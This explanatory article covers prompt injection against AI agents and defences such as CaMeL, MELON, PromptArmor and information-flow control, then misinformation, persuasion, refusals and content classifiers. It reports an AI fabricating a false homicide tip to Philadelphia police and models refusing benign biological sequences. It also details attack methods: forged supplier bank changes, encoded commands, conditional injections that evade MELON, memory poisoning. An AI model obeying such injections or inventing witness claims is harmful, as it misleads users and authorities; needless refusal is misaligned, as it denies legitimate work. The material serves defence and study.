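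David C writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), that inside a model "there is only ever 'next token'". The post gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score a CV in which the applicant has hidden a sentence telling the model to approve it. This is prompt injection, a term that dates from 2022. It is *indirect* when the attacker, like this applicant, has no access to the system and plants the text in something the model will later read.

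### From a web page to a tool call

An injected instruction can pass through one model and take effect in another. In an invented example, an accounts office uses a research model that reads suppliers' websites and writes short notes, and a payments model that reads the notes and can change supplier records. An attacker has taken over one page on a supplier's site.

1. The attacker adds a notice to the page. It announces that the supplier has changed banks and asks customers to update their records before the next payment.
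2. The research model summarises the page. Its note reports the change of bank, the new account number and the request to update records, all of which is an accurate account of the page.
3. The office's software passes the note to the payments model. The note now comes from inside the company, and the address of the web page may no longer be attached.
4. The payments model calls its record-changing tool with the supplier's name and the attacker's account number. The call is valid, and the payments model has permission to make it.

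The attacker's request remained in the research model's paraphrase, but the office lost the note's *provenance*, the record of where its content came from. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, treat most weaknesses of this kind as failures of information flow, provenance, privilege and state (what a system keeps from one task to the next). They point out that the same string can be harmless in an isolated chatbot but dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. Someone assessing the research model alone would have found little to worry about, because it could only write notes.

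### Three views of prompt injection

Security specialists disagree about what kind of problem prompt injection is. David C reports that many specialists with web application experience assume it resembles SQL injection, an attack on database commands, which programs usually write in SQL. In both cases a system treats an attacker's data as an instruction, but the resemblance is limited. If the two were more alike, engineers could look for an equivalent of the parameterised query and fix the underlying problem.

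Nobody has found a reliable way to separate instructions from data within the model. Developers can mark the passages that are data, train models to give priority to instructions, or try to detect injections. David C regards all of these as attempts to impose the distinction on a technology that lacks it. Microsoft found that marking data makes injection harder, and even putting outside text between simple labels can reduce it. But these measures only make attacks less likely to succeed, so the comparison with SQL injection is misleading if it implies an equally complete fix.

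The NCSC post calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A *confused deputy* is a program that is tricked into using its powers on behalf of someone who has fewer. Ravia's account of EchoLeak made much the same comparison. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, for example by making it check whose request it is carrying out. David C doubts that a language model will ever make that check reliably, and advises against using one where an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

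The post therefore recommends *deterministic* safeguards outside the model, meaning ordinary code that applies the same rule whatever the model has read. One such rule, borrowed from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model's privileges drop to those of any party whose text it processes. Under this strict form of least privilege, the payments model could not change a bank account after reading a note based on a stranger's web page. It could not process a genuine change either, so a person would have to. The post also advises logging tool calls, because attackers usually need several tries and the failed calls may reveal them.

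OpenAI compares prompt injection to deceiving a person, defining it in *Understanding prompt injections* as a type of social engineering attack specific to conversational AI. *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), also from OpenAI, describes an attack that outside researchers reported in 2025. An email about a company restructuring lists some plausible tasks, then states that the reader's AI assistant has full authorisation to send an employee's name and address to a "compliance validation system". In tests, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails about a process for new employees.

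OpenAI concludes that filters on incoming text, sold as "AI firewalls", usually miss such messages, because recognising one is as hard as recognising a lie and the filter often lacks the necessary context. OpenAI compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Because some customers will deceive the worker, the employer's software caps the refunds.

ChatGPT has a similar control, Safe Url, which is designed to detect when information from a conversation is about to go to a third party. It then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to find another way. The design follows from source-sink analysis, in which an attacker needs both a *source*, a way to influence the system, and a *sink*, a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Safe Url restricts the sink, which here is the ability to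 send information to a third party.

The Decoder, a technology news site, calls OpenAI's comparison of prompt injection to scams misleading, and the comparison does fail in some respects. A phishing email fools only some of the people who receive it, whereas a thousand copies of the same model may all respond to an injection in the same way. Some models also respond to strings of gibberish that would not persuade a person.

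In practice, though, OpenAI and the NCSC recommend similar controls. A refund cap is a deterministic safeguard, and under either approach, the accounts office could require a phone call to the supplier before anyone changes a bank account. OpenAI also says that prompt injection is "unlikely ever to be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). They disagree more about what better models can achieve. OpenAI expects a "maximally intelligent" model to resist social engineering better than a person would, while David C attributes the weakness to how language models work, however capable they are.

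### What each defence has to observe

Developers can train a model to *rank instructions*, giving priority first to the operator's, then to the user's, and last to any in a document or tool result. The model then needs a reliable marker of where each passage came from. If the software in the accounts office presented the research model's note as a message from a trusted colleague, the payments model could apply the ranking correctly and still follow the attacker's request. Even with correct markers, training only makes the right behaviour more likely, and an attacker can keep trying new wordings.

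An *injection detector* examines text before the agent acts on it. Some detectors are small classifiers, often built on a compact language model called DeBERTa. Others, such as PromptArmor, use a large language model. PromptArmor, which shares its name with the security company that reported the Rovo flaw, finds suspected instructions and removes them.

Any such detector has to receive exactly the same input as the agent, including comments in a web page's source that the browser does not display, and be able to interpret as much of it as the agent can. Chang and colleagues describe a 2024 attack on Anthropic's Claude in which the user had asked the model to follow setup instructions in a PDF. Claude rejected a plainly written destructive command but decoded and ran the same command when the attacker disguised it with two simple codes.

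A detector that checks each text separately can also miss an attack that spans several texts. In another of their cases, the coding agent Devin read a web page with instructions to start a server giving access to its files and then visit a second page. The second page had instructions to open the server to the internet and send out its address. To catch the forged change of bank, the detector would need to check whether the supplier really has a new account, and that information is in neither the web page nor the note.

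Other detectors watch what the agent does. MELON runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's task masked, and compares the tool calls. If the agent makes the same call both times, the call probably came from the data rather than the user. An attacker can evade MELON by adding a condition to the injected instruction, such as "only if the user asks you to pay this invoice". The condition isn't met when the user's task is masked, so the instruction stays inactive in that run.

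A system can also *separate planning from untrusted data*. One model receives only the user's request and writes a plan, which is a list of tool calls with gaps for the values. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and supplies the values. This resembles a parameterised query, because the structure is complete before either model reads any untrusted text. If the clerk asks for a summary, text in the invoice cannot add a payment to the plan.

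To enforce the plan, the system must see the user's request and every tool call, including its values. An attacker can still put a false value into a gap in the plan. The method also works poorly for some tasks. For example, if the clerk asks the assistant to do whatever the supplier's letter requires, nobody can write the plan without reading the letter.

*Information-flow control* labels data by source and sensitivity, and blocks uses that the labels forbid. The labels have to follow the data through the model. Since any word of a model's output may depend on any word of its prompt, the safe rule is to label the output as no more trustworthy than its least trustworthy input:

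trust(output) = min(trust(input₁), …, trust(inputₖ))

The research model's note would inherit the web page's "untrusted" label, and ordinary code would block the note from setting a bank account. That protection would hold even if the attacker had fooled both models. The drawback is that after a model reads one email from a stranger, everything it writes is untrusted.

Information-flow control also depends on correct labels. An instruction from a dishonest employee arrives with a trusted label, and untrusted text can gain one by passing through memory. Chang and colleagues describe a 2026 attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which the user asked for a summary of a document about Albert Einstein. Instructions in the document led Copilot to write the summary and then ask whether it had been helpful. Either answer caused Copilot to store a malicious instruction in its long-term memory, where it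 could affect later conversations. If the system treats its own memory as trusted, it will then treat the attacker's instruction as trusted. The defence therefore has to track what enters both memory and the prompt.

### Changing actions and changing content

These weaknesses depend on the kind of injection, so a defence that stops one kind may miss another. Chang and colleagues sort injections along nine dimensions, each with two categories. They include a dimension only if it affects which defences work and no other dimension covers it. They also classify each instruction together with the user's task and the system that reads it.

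| Dimension | The two categories |
|---|---|
| Source label | The system treats the source as untrusted, or as trusted |
| Fragmentation | One text contains the whole attack, or several texts contain parts of it |
| Presentation visibility | The user's view shows the instruction, or hides it |
| Instruction interpretability | A reviewer can read the instruction directly, or has to decode or translate it |
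| Conditionality | The instruction applies always, or only if a condition holds |
| Agent state modification | The instruction affects only the current work, or changes something the agent keeps |
| Topic relation | The instruction is unrelated to the user's task, or concerns it |
| Intended effect | The instruction changes which actions the agent takes, or only their content |
| Original-task completion | The attacker wants the user's task to fail, or to succeed |

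The intended effect of an attack comes closest to the distinction between exploit-level and meaning-level threats. *Tool-selection manipulation* adds, removes, replaces or reorders the agent's actions. *Content-only manipulation* keeps the sequence of actions the same and changes only what the agent writes or passes to a tool. In the paper's example, a user asks for a summary of an unpaid invoice. An injected instruction to pay the invoice adds an action. An injected instruction to report the total as $50 instead of $500 changes only the figure, and the agent still produces the one summary the user asked for.

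A defence that checks the names and order of tool calls will detect the payment but not the false total. It will also miss a user-requested payment that goes to the wrong account, because the recipient is part of the call's content. If an attacker changes both actions and content, a defence may block the extra action but let the false content through.

A content-only manipulation can still be an exploit-level threat, however. One of the paper's real cases is a later version of the terminal attack Embrace The Red demonstrated. A user asks a command-line assistant about one customer in a spreadsheet. An instruction the attacker has written in a cell makes the assistant put data from other rows into a terminal control code. The attack is content-only because the assistant only writes an answer, but the terminal then acts on the control code and leaks the data, which is an exploit-level harm.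 Chang and colleagues classify attacks by what the attacker makes the agent do, while the levels depend on how the output causes harm at its receiver.

The boundary between the categories can also be hard to draw. In one test case, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the injection tells it to send as much money as possible to another account. A model labelled this case content-only, since the agent makes one payment either way, but the human label was tool-selection. The paper suggests one possible reason: the agent may first have to look up the balance, which would be an extra action.

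Existing test sets contain few of the less familiar kinds of attack. Most of their attacks are visible, unconditional, written in plain language and contained in one text, and make no lasting change to the agent. Chang and colleagues paired the rarer categories across all nine dimensions, which gave 36 combinations. The nine test sets they examined have no tests for 15 of these combinations.

### The test on 40 AgentDojo cases

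To find out whether this gap matters, Chang and colleagues rewrote tests from AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated tasks for agents, with attacks planted in the data that the agents read. They took all 40 user tasks from its office-work section and paired each with a randomly chosen attack. They then had a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, write a variant of each case in which the injection was conditional, concerned the user's task and changed only content. The model produced an acceptable variant on the first attempt for 35 cases and within three attempts for the other five.

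The main agent was GPT-5.6-Luna, a cheaper model from the same family. The researchers ran it alone and with four defences: MELON, PromptArmor, a DeBERTa classifier, and CaMeL, which separates planning from untrusted data and enforces rules on tool calls. They also tested Meta's SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection. For each run, they measured *attack success*, the share of cases in which the attacker achieved their goal, and *utility*, the share in which the agent completed the user's task despite the attack.

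No attack succeeded on the original cases in any of these setups. On the variants, 17.5% succeeded against both the undefended Luna and SecAlign-70B, so special training gave SecAlign-70B no visible advantage over an ordinary recent model here. The researchers repeated the test with two older models as the agent, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o mini. The table gives attack success on the variants, followed by utility. A dash marks a value that appears in the paper only as a plotted point.

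| Defence | GPT-5.6-Luna | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% / – | 25% / 35% | 45% / 70% |
| CaMeL | 2.5% / 27.5% | 2.5% / 25% | 5% / 32.5% |
| MELON | 20% / – | 20% / 35% | – / – |
| DeBERTa | 7.5% / 40% | 12.5% / 22.5% | – / – |
| PromptArmor | 7.5% / 90% | 5% / 35% | 12.5% / 75% |

CaMeL had the lowest attack success with Luna but completed only 27.5% of the users' tasks. Luna without a defense had completed all of them on the original cases. CaMeL's low attack success may be partly due to the tasks it left unfinished, since an attacker cannot falsify an answer that the agent never gives. PromptArmor let through three attacks with Luna, compared with one for CaMeL, but completed 90% of the tasks. In this test, PromptArmor looks like the better choice for an office that needs its assistant to complete tasks.

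MELON's design may explain its poor result. The condition could keep the injection inactive during the masked run, and an attack that changes only the wording of an answer adds no tool call for MELON to compare. It is unclear from the experiment which mattered more.

With only 40 cases, each one counts for 2.5 percentage points, so MELON's 20% is just one case worse than no defence. The seven successes without a defence give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 32%. The researchers also chose Luna partly because none of the original attacks had succeeded against it, so its attack success rate could only rise. This objection is somewhat weaker because attack success also rose against the older models, from 5% to 25% for Llama and from 0% to 45% for GPT-4o mini.

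The variants differ from the originals in three properties at once, so the increase cannot be attributed to content-only manipulation. A condition may help an attack get past some defences, and an instruction about the user's own task may be harder to distinguish from legitimate text. The rewriting could also change the user's task, the attacker's goal and the test for success. Chang and colleagues treat the shifts as descriptive and do not attribute them to any one property.

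The attacker's goal can also become much milder. One original injection asks the agent to email every file in the user's cloud storage to a stranger. In a separate example of a content-only version, the agent adds a sentence to its answer giving that stranger's address as the contact for file support. An agent might well refuse the first request and comply with the second, even if changing content were no easier in general. Variants that differ from the originals in only one property would help separate these explanations. The paper gives examples of such variants but no success rates for them.

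### Measurements on newer models

The largest recent test of prompt injection was a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Participants tried to hijack an agent without its user noticing. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) reports that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, and that every model failed at least once.

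Gray Swan then built a fixed test from attacks that had worked across several models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published on 1 September, gives results for 1,804 of these attacks in 37 scenarios. Against Fable 5.1, a single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time. With 15 attempts, the success rate was 4.8% against Claude Opus 5 and 9.2% against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the best model from another developer. Most of the others were between 24% and 53%. The Claude models had no safeguards specific to prompt injection in this test, although filters for other risks sent about a quarter of Fable 5.1's runs to an older Claude model.

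Such figures depend heavily on the choice of attacks. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gives an earlier result of 2.0% for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's test. By September, the reported set had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Opus 5's figure had more than doubled. Anthropic had also changed some other test conditions, so the new attacks may not account for the whole rise.

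Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security, so it also used Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan had trained on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models. Shade made 200 attempts against Fable 5.1 in each scenario. Of these attempts, 9.26% succeeded, and at least one succeeded in 31 of the 40 scenarios. If every attempt had had the same independent chance of success, the probability of at least one success in a scenario would have been 1 − (1 − 0.0926)²⁰⁰, or almost exactly 1. In nine scenarios, all 200 attempts failed, so the successes must have been concentrated in the more vulnerable scenarios.

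Anthropic also runs detectors, which it calls probes, on the results that tools return to the model. The probes stopped more than three quarters of the attempts that would otherwise have succeeded, reducing the success rate to 2.05%, but a persistent attacker could still succeed at least once in 18 scenarios, almost half of the total. These conditions favour the attacker, who in practice would know the target system less well and would risk discovery by trying 200 times.

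Shade's results also suggest that more capable models are not automatically harder to fool. Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 as its most capable model, yet Shade succeeded in 0.3% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 5 and in only seven of its scenarios. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection test. It also reports that the model is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

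According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI's automated attacker succeeded in about 0.05% of direct attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the user tries to override higher-ranked instructions. Indirect attacks, which arrive through emails, web pages or tools, succeeded 3.77% of the time. The tests differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that ranking instructions works better against attacks that come directly from the user.

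Indirect attacks on Luna succeeded 2.94% of the time on average. Chang and colleagues tested the same model without added defences and recorded success rates of 0% on their original cases and 17.5% on their variants. A buyer who saw only one of these figures could badly misjudge how often Luna fails.

Low scores on these tests are also weak evidence about false content. Gray Swan's scenarios test for irreversible harmful actions, such as leaking private data, destroying files or making unintended payments. Anthropic's coding agent adds a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attacker has to get past both that classifier and the probes. But an agent that reports $50 instead of $500 makes no dangerous tool call for the classifier to block.

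## Harmful content that reaches human readers, and the controls on it

An agent that reports a $500 invoice as $50 can pass every check on its actions, and the person who reads the false figure may believe it. A person may also use an agent's accurate text to hurt somebody else, which requires different controls.

*Harm to the reader* covers falsehood, manipulation and fraud. For example, the reader might go to vote on the wrong day, change their mind because of a misleading argument, or pay a criminal. In *harm through the reader*, the reader gets what they wanted, such as working instructions for making a poison, and other people suffer as a result.

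A reader who wants to vote will welcome a correction or a link to the official rules, but one who wants to make a poison will ignore a warning, and correcting a mistake in the instructions makes that reader more dangerous. When readers could use a text to harm others, a developer mostly has to withhold it or limit who can get it. Both measures also affect toxicologists with legitimate reasons to ask.

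One text can do both kinds of harm in turn. If a scammer asks a chatbot for a letter that appears to come from a bank, the developer can try to make the chatbot refuse. If the scammer gets the letter anyway, the person who opens it needs a warning or a way to check with the bank. Like the forged Emulex press release, the letter can work without any technical trick.

Neither kind of harm requires an attacker. AI Democracy Projects (2024), a research group that tested chatbots on election questions, distinguished deliberate disinformation, which dominated discussion, from "hundreds of small mistakes, falsehoods, and misconceptions". The group feared that voters who got enough partly correct answers would give up in frustration.

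### Wrong answers about voting

In those 2024 tests, most of the expert raters judged about half of the answers inaccurate, according to Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*. Meta's Llama 2, for example, told a user that Californians could vote by text message, which no US state allows.

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good commissioned a much larger test from the firm Dewey Digital. The researchers put questions to ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google's search engine. They took the questions word for word from Google's list of popular searches, covering the voting rules and every candidate in 63 close races. By late October they had collected 151,872 answers.

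Gardner's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* reports interim results from an October sample, in which 13.9% of the answers about how to vote contained a wrong or outdated fact. The share that could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline, was 5.9%, so more than half of the faulty answers probably would not have caused anyone to lose their vote.

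About a third of Claude's answers on voting contained a wrong or outdated fact, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Voting questions asked in Spanish produced a refusal, an error or no answer 32% of the time, compared with 14% for the same questions in English. A missing answer is safer than a wrong date, but it still leaves the voter without help.

These figures have limits. Gardner does not give the number of voting answers behind each chatbot's rate, so the margins of error are unclear. Popular searches are also short, and a user in conversation might get a better answer by mentioning their state. Some of the products were also changing during the test. In an update of 20 October, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that ChatGPT now drew on registration and voting details from Democracy Works, an organisation that compiles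 them with election officials.

Anthropic's own publications cover use more than accuracy. *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week before the election and found that about 0.51% of US conversations were about elections or voting. On Election Day the share was above 5%, according to *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). The later report states that the company's safeguards pointed people to reliable sources, but that does not show how many answers were right. The roughly tenfold rise means that many people ask when they have little time left to discover a mistake.

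Whether chatbots leave voters worse informed depends on what people would have used instead. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that few voters would spend hours researching their options in a county clerk's office. A year earlier, Velez would have recommended an ordinary internet search over a chatbot, but chatbots have since become more accurate.

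Other tests had mixed results. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) found that chatbots correctly debunked false narratives about three quarters of the time. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, told NPR that traditional search tools were never perfectly useful or neutral either. But The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026) cites a monitor run by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, in which ten leading chatbots repeated false claims in 35% of responses to news questions in August 2025, up from 18% a year earlier.

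### Experiments on persuasion

A reader can catch a wrong polling date by looking it up, but manipulation is harder to identify because people may change their minds for good or bad reasons. Researchers can at least measure how much a conversation changes opinions by randomly assigning people to different chatbots or a comparison group and then asking for their views.

The largest such study is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), which also appeared in *Science*. In three experiments with 76,977 participants, the researchers used 19 language models to argue about 707 political issues. They then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models made.

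Training a model to persuade raised its persuasiveness by as much as 51%, and instructions on how to argue raised it by as much as 27%. These increases are relative, so if an ordinary chatbot moved opinion by 10 points on a 100-point scale, a 51% increase would bring the shift to about 15 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual and using a larger model mattered less. A campaign might therefore get a persuasive chatbot by training a modest model to persuade, without access to the most advanced one.

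The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the added persuasion to the models' ability to find and use information quickly. The false claims may not have caused it, since a model that tries to produce as many facts as possible may run out of accurate ones. This affects the choice of control because a fact-checker could remove the false claims and leave a one-sided selection of true ones that persuades almost as well.

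*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested AI against stronger human opponents. Its first study included randomly chosen online workers, the best performers from a separate persuasion tournament, and elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The AI was more persuasive than the experts. However, the contest was in writing, which suits a model that can compose a detailed reply in seconds better than it suits debaters, who mostly train to speak.

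Neither experiment measures how often chatbots change votes. In the week that Anthropic analysed, users asked Claude whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01% of US conversations. But Anthropic later found that people were much more likely to ask for help deciding on judicial races and ballot measures. Voters often know little about these contests, so a chatbot's answer may influence them more. Campaigns can also start conversations. The debating study cites reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for two-way text conversations with the public.

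### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

The reader may also be someone who never chose to use AI. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page, on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, had a form for tips from the public.

Claude filled in and submitted the form. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which Claude wrote that it might have information about the case and remembered "seeing someone matching the description" near a street named on the page. Claude had seen nobody, and the page contained no description of the perpetrator. Anthropic had forbidden Claude to buy anything, sign in or register anywhere, give personal data, or submit something destructive,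 but had not ruled out submitting forms.

The website's software worked as intended. The tip form accepts text from strangers, and this was a valid entry with no script or control code in it. Displaying the tip as inert text would not have changed its meaning, and a faithful paraphrase would have been just as false, so it was a meaning-level threat by both tests. Neither output encoding nor a schema for the form could have helped, because an honest witness might have written the same words.

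According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the site marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, almost 12 weeks later. They called the delay "unacceptable" and told technology companies to prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which disclosed the incident, describes the real-world effects of this and the other cases it covers as minimal. That seems right for the tip, though it was partly luck. If the spam filter had let it through, a detective might have spent time looking for a witness who did not exist. There was also no outside attacker to detect, because Claude had made up the task itself.

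### Why harmful meaning has no grammar

Output encoding relies on the grammar of a web page or a database command, but no grammar determines which sentences are harmful. "Polls close at 8 p.m." is true in one state and false in another, and it may stop being true when the law changes. "The supplier is owed £41,000" is either correct or a costly error, depending on a number in a different document.

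Danger also depends on the reader. A nurse needs to know the fatal dose of a drug to avoid giving it, and a poisoner could use the same information to choose a dose. The risk of giving a fact to the same reader can also change from day to day.

Let *h*(*s*, *r*, *c*) equal 1 if text *s* causes harm to or through reader *r* in circumstances *c*, and 0 if it does not. A filter that sees only the text computes some *f*(*s*), which is the same for every reader. If a text stating a fatal dose gives *h* = 0 for a nurse and *h* = 1 for a poisoner, *f* must be wrong about one of them. A more capable filter would have the same problem, because the text does not contain the information that distinguishes the two cases.

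There is also no equivalent for harmful meaning of encoding, which disarms a script without changing what the user sees. Removing a dose from a response to keep it from a poisoner also keeps it from a nurse who needs it. The available controls therefore rely on judgment, by a model or a person, which can wrongly block useful content or let harmful content through.

### Refusal training

Developers train models to decline certain requests using many examples of requests to refuse and to answer. The model can use the whole conversation, including any reason the user gives, although it usually can't verify that reason.

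Refusals are most useful against harm that readers could cause with a model's output. They do much less to prevent factual errors, because a question about a voter registration deadline wouldn't normally trigger a refusal, even if the model's answer is wrong. Refusing every question about voting would prevent these errors, but voters would have to look for answers elsewhere.

*BioFirewall* (2026) shows how much refusals can vary, even among one company's models. The researchers asked models to screen biological sequences, some from toxins and some benign, and counted how often each model refused to engage with a sequence at all.

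| Model | Refused toxins | Refused benign sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |

Opus 4.8 refused nearly as many toxins as Sonnet 5 but less than a fifth as many benign sequences, which is a large difference for a biologist doing ordinary work. A low rate of wrongful refusals means little without the rate of correct refusals, because a model that identifies no hazards also raises no false alarms about them. This was true of Haiku 4.5, which allowed every sequence except a benign one that it rejected for containing invalid codes.

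*BioFirewall* also cautions against counting a refusal as a successful detection. A model may refuse because a request looks like a sensitive subject, without having worked out what the sequence does. The measured share of toxins detected changed by a factor of about ten depending on whether refusals counted as correct warnings. The models' task in this experiment was to screen the sequences, so a refusal also left the screening undone.

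### Content classifiers

A *content classifier* is a model that judges whether a text falls into a prohibited or harmful category. Its decision is separate from the main model's, so it can block an answer that the main model would have given. Developers can adjust its sensitivity without retraining the main model.

The best-documented examples are Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which guard against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic generates training examples for them from a "constitution", a written set of rules about prohibited and permitted content. The first version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of 5,000 Claude conversations (about 19 conversations) and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

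*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor to this system. The older system used one classifier for the user's request and another for the model's answer. The newer *exchange classifier* reads the answer together with the request, and keeps checking while the model is writing. The request provides some of the context that the answer alone lacks. For example, "Yes, that amount is enough" is harmless in reply to a question about flour, but not to one about a fatal dose.

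Reading everything with a large classifier takes a lot of compute, so the researchers put one that needs less in front of it. In an early version of this two-stage design, the first classifier passed about 10% of conversations to the large one. The design can tolerate many false alarms at the first stage because a flag there only leads to a closer look.

The final system uses a *linear probe* for the first stage. A probe reads numbers that the main model has already calculated while writing, which makes it very cheap. At each token it computes

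p = σ(w · ψ + b)

where ψ is the list of internal numbers, w and b are values set during training, and σ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. The researchers averaged scores over neighbouring tokens during training, so that one alarming word would not be enough to mark a text as harmful. Suspicious exchanges go to a second stage that combines a probe with a separate classifier. The whole system costs less than a fortieth as much as the single exchange classifier.

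Anthropic ran the final system on real traffic without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05% of that traffic. Some of those flags may have been correct, so the system would have wrongly refused at most 0.05% of the traffic.

To measure protection, the researchers offered rewards to people who could get detailed answers to eight prohibited questions. They counted a single attack method as a *high-risk vulnerability* if it worked on more than five of the eight and produced answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. The results for three of the systems follow.

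| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Vulnerabilities per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 |
| Two-stage exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 |

The exchange classifier's rate is less than half that of the older system, but that rate is based on two vulnerabilities. If the systems were equally weak, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would still occur about a quarter of the time. The two-stage test also favoured the exchange classifier, though it used different questions and a different reward scheme.

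The final system did best of all those tested. In more than 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody found a method that made it answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would. This is strong evidence that the defence works on a narrow set of subjects, but a classifier for weapons instructions would not flag a wrong election date. The test also did not measure what percentage of harmful answers the system would catch in ordinary use.

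### When harmful outputs are rare

A classifier can have low error rates and still be wrong about most of the outputs it flags. Suppose a company's models produce 1,000,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its classifier catches 95% of the harmful outputs and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

- Of the 1,000 harmful outputs, the classifier catches 950 and misses 50.
- Of the 999,000 harmless outputs, it flags 9,990.
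- The total number of flags is 10,940, and 950 ÷ 10,940 is 8.7%.

Under 9% of the flags are right, because the harmless outputs outnumber the harmful ones by 999 to 1. In general, if a share *p* of outputs is harmful, the classifier catches a share *d* of them, and it flags a share *a* of the harmless ones, then

share of flags that are right = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*a*)

Real rates can be more extreme than those in the example. Anthropic found that about 0.002% of conversations, or 20 in a million, contained requests that broke its rules on election integrity. That estimate is rough because it represents only five of the 250,000 conversations sampled, and it excludes any violations the analysis missed. The table combines this rate with the 0.05% flag rate that Cunningham and colleagues measured, and assumes throughout that the classifier catches 95% of violations.

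| Harmful share | False-alarm rate | Caught per million | False alarms per million | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 950 | 500 | 66% |
| 0.002% | 1% | 19 | 10,000 | 0.2% |
| 0.002% | 0.05% | 19 | 500 | 3.7% |

Reducing false alarms would raise the share of flags that are correct far more than catching the last 5% of harmful outputs. If the classifier in the original example caught every harmful output, that share would rise only from 8.7% to 9.1%.

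A second check can also help. Suppose another classifier with the same error rates examines the 10,940 flagged outputs, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. It would again flag about 900 of the harmful outputs and 100 of the harmless ones, so 90% of the remaining flags would be right. However, the number of missed harmful outputs would almost double, from 50 to about 98. In practice the improvement would probably be smaller, because a text that confuses one classifier will often confuse another.

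The acceptable false-positive rate depends on what the company does after a flag. If it only adds a link to an official page, 9,990 unnecessary links do little damage. If it blocks the answer or suspends the user's account, it penalises users for 9,990 harmless outputs.

### Checking claims against sources

A system can check an answer for content that could harm readers by comparing it with a source, rather than by judging whether it looks harmful. The system has to pick out each factual claim, find a relevant passage, and judge whether the passage supports the claim. Any of these steps can fail, but judging a claim against a passage is often easier than judging it from memory.

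The method works best where one authority can settle the question, as when the accounts office has the invoice or a voter's registration deadline has an official answer. OpenAI takes advantage of this through its arrangement with Democracy Works and its use of live vote counts from the Associated Press. Velez likewise told The Philadelphia Inquirer that election tools should ideally rely on a curated, verified database instead of material from across the internet.

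Citing sources does not ensure that an answer is correct. The chatbots in the midterm test gave 1,571,181 citations, or about ten per answer, and still got 13.9% of the voting answers in the October sample wrong or out of date. A cited page can be genuine but out of date, or the chatbot can misread a correct page. Readers might catch either mistake by opening the link, but someone who asked a chatbot to save time may not open it.

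The wording of a question also affects which sources a chatbot cites. Gardner reports that when the researchers asked about common attacks on a candidate, the share of citations to reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18% to 4%. Local news rose to 31%, and partisan outlets reached 8.3%. For Spanish questions, only 15% of citations to official sources led to a page in Spanish, so some of the voters who most needed to check an answer would have had trouble reading the evidence.

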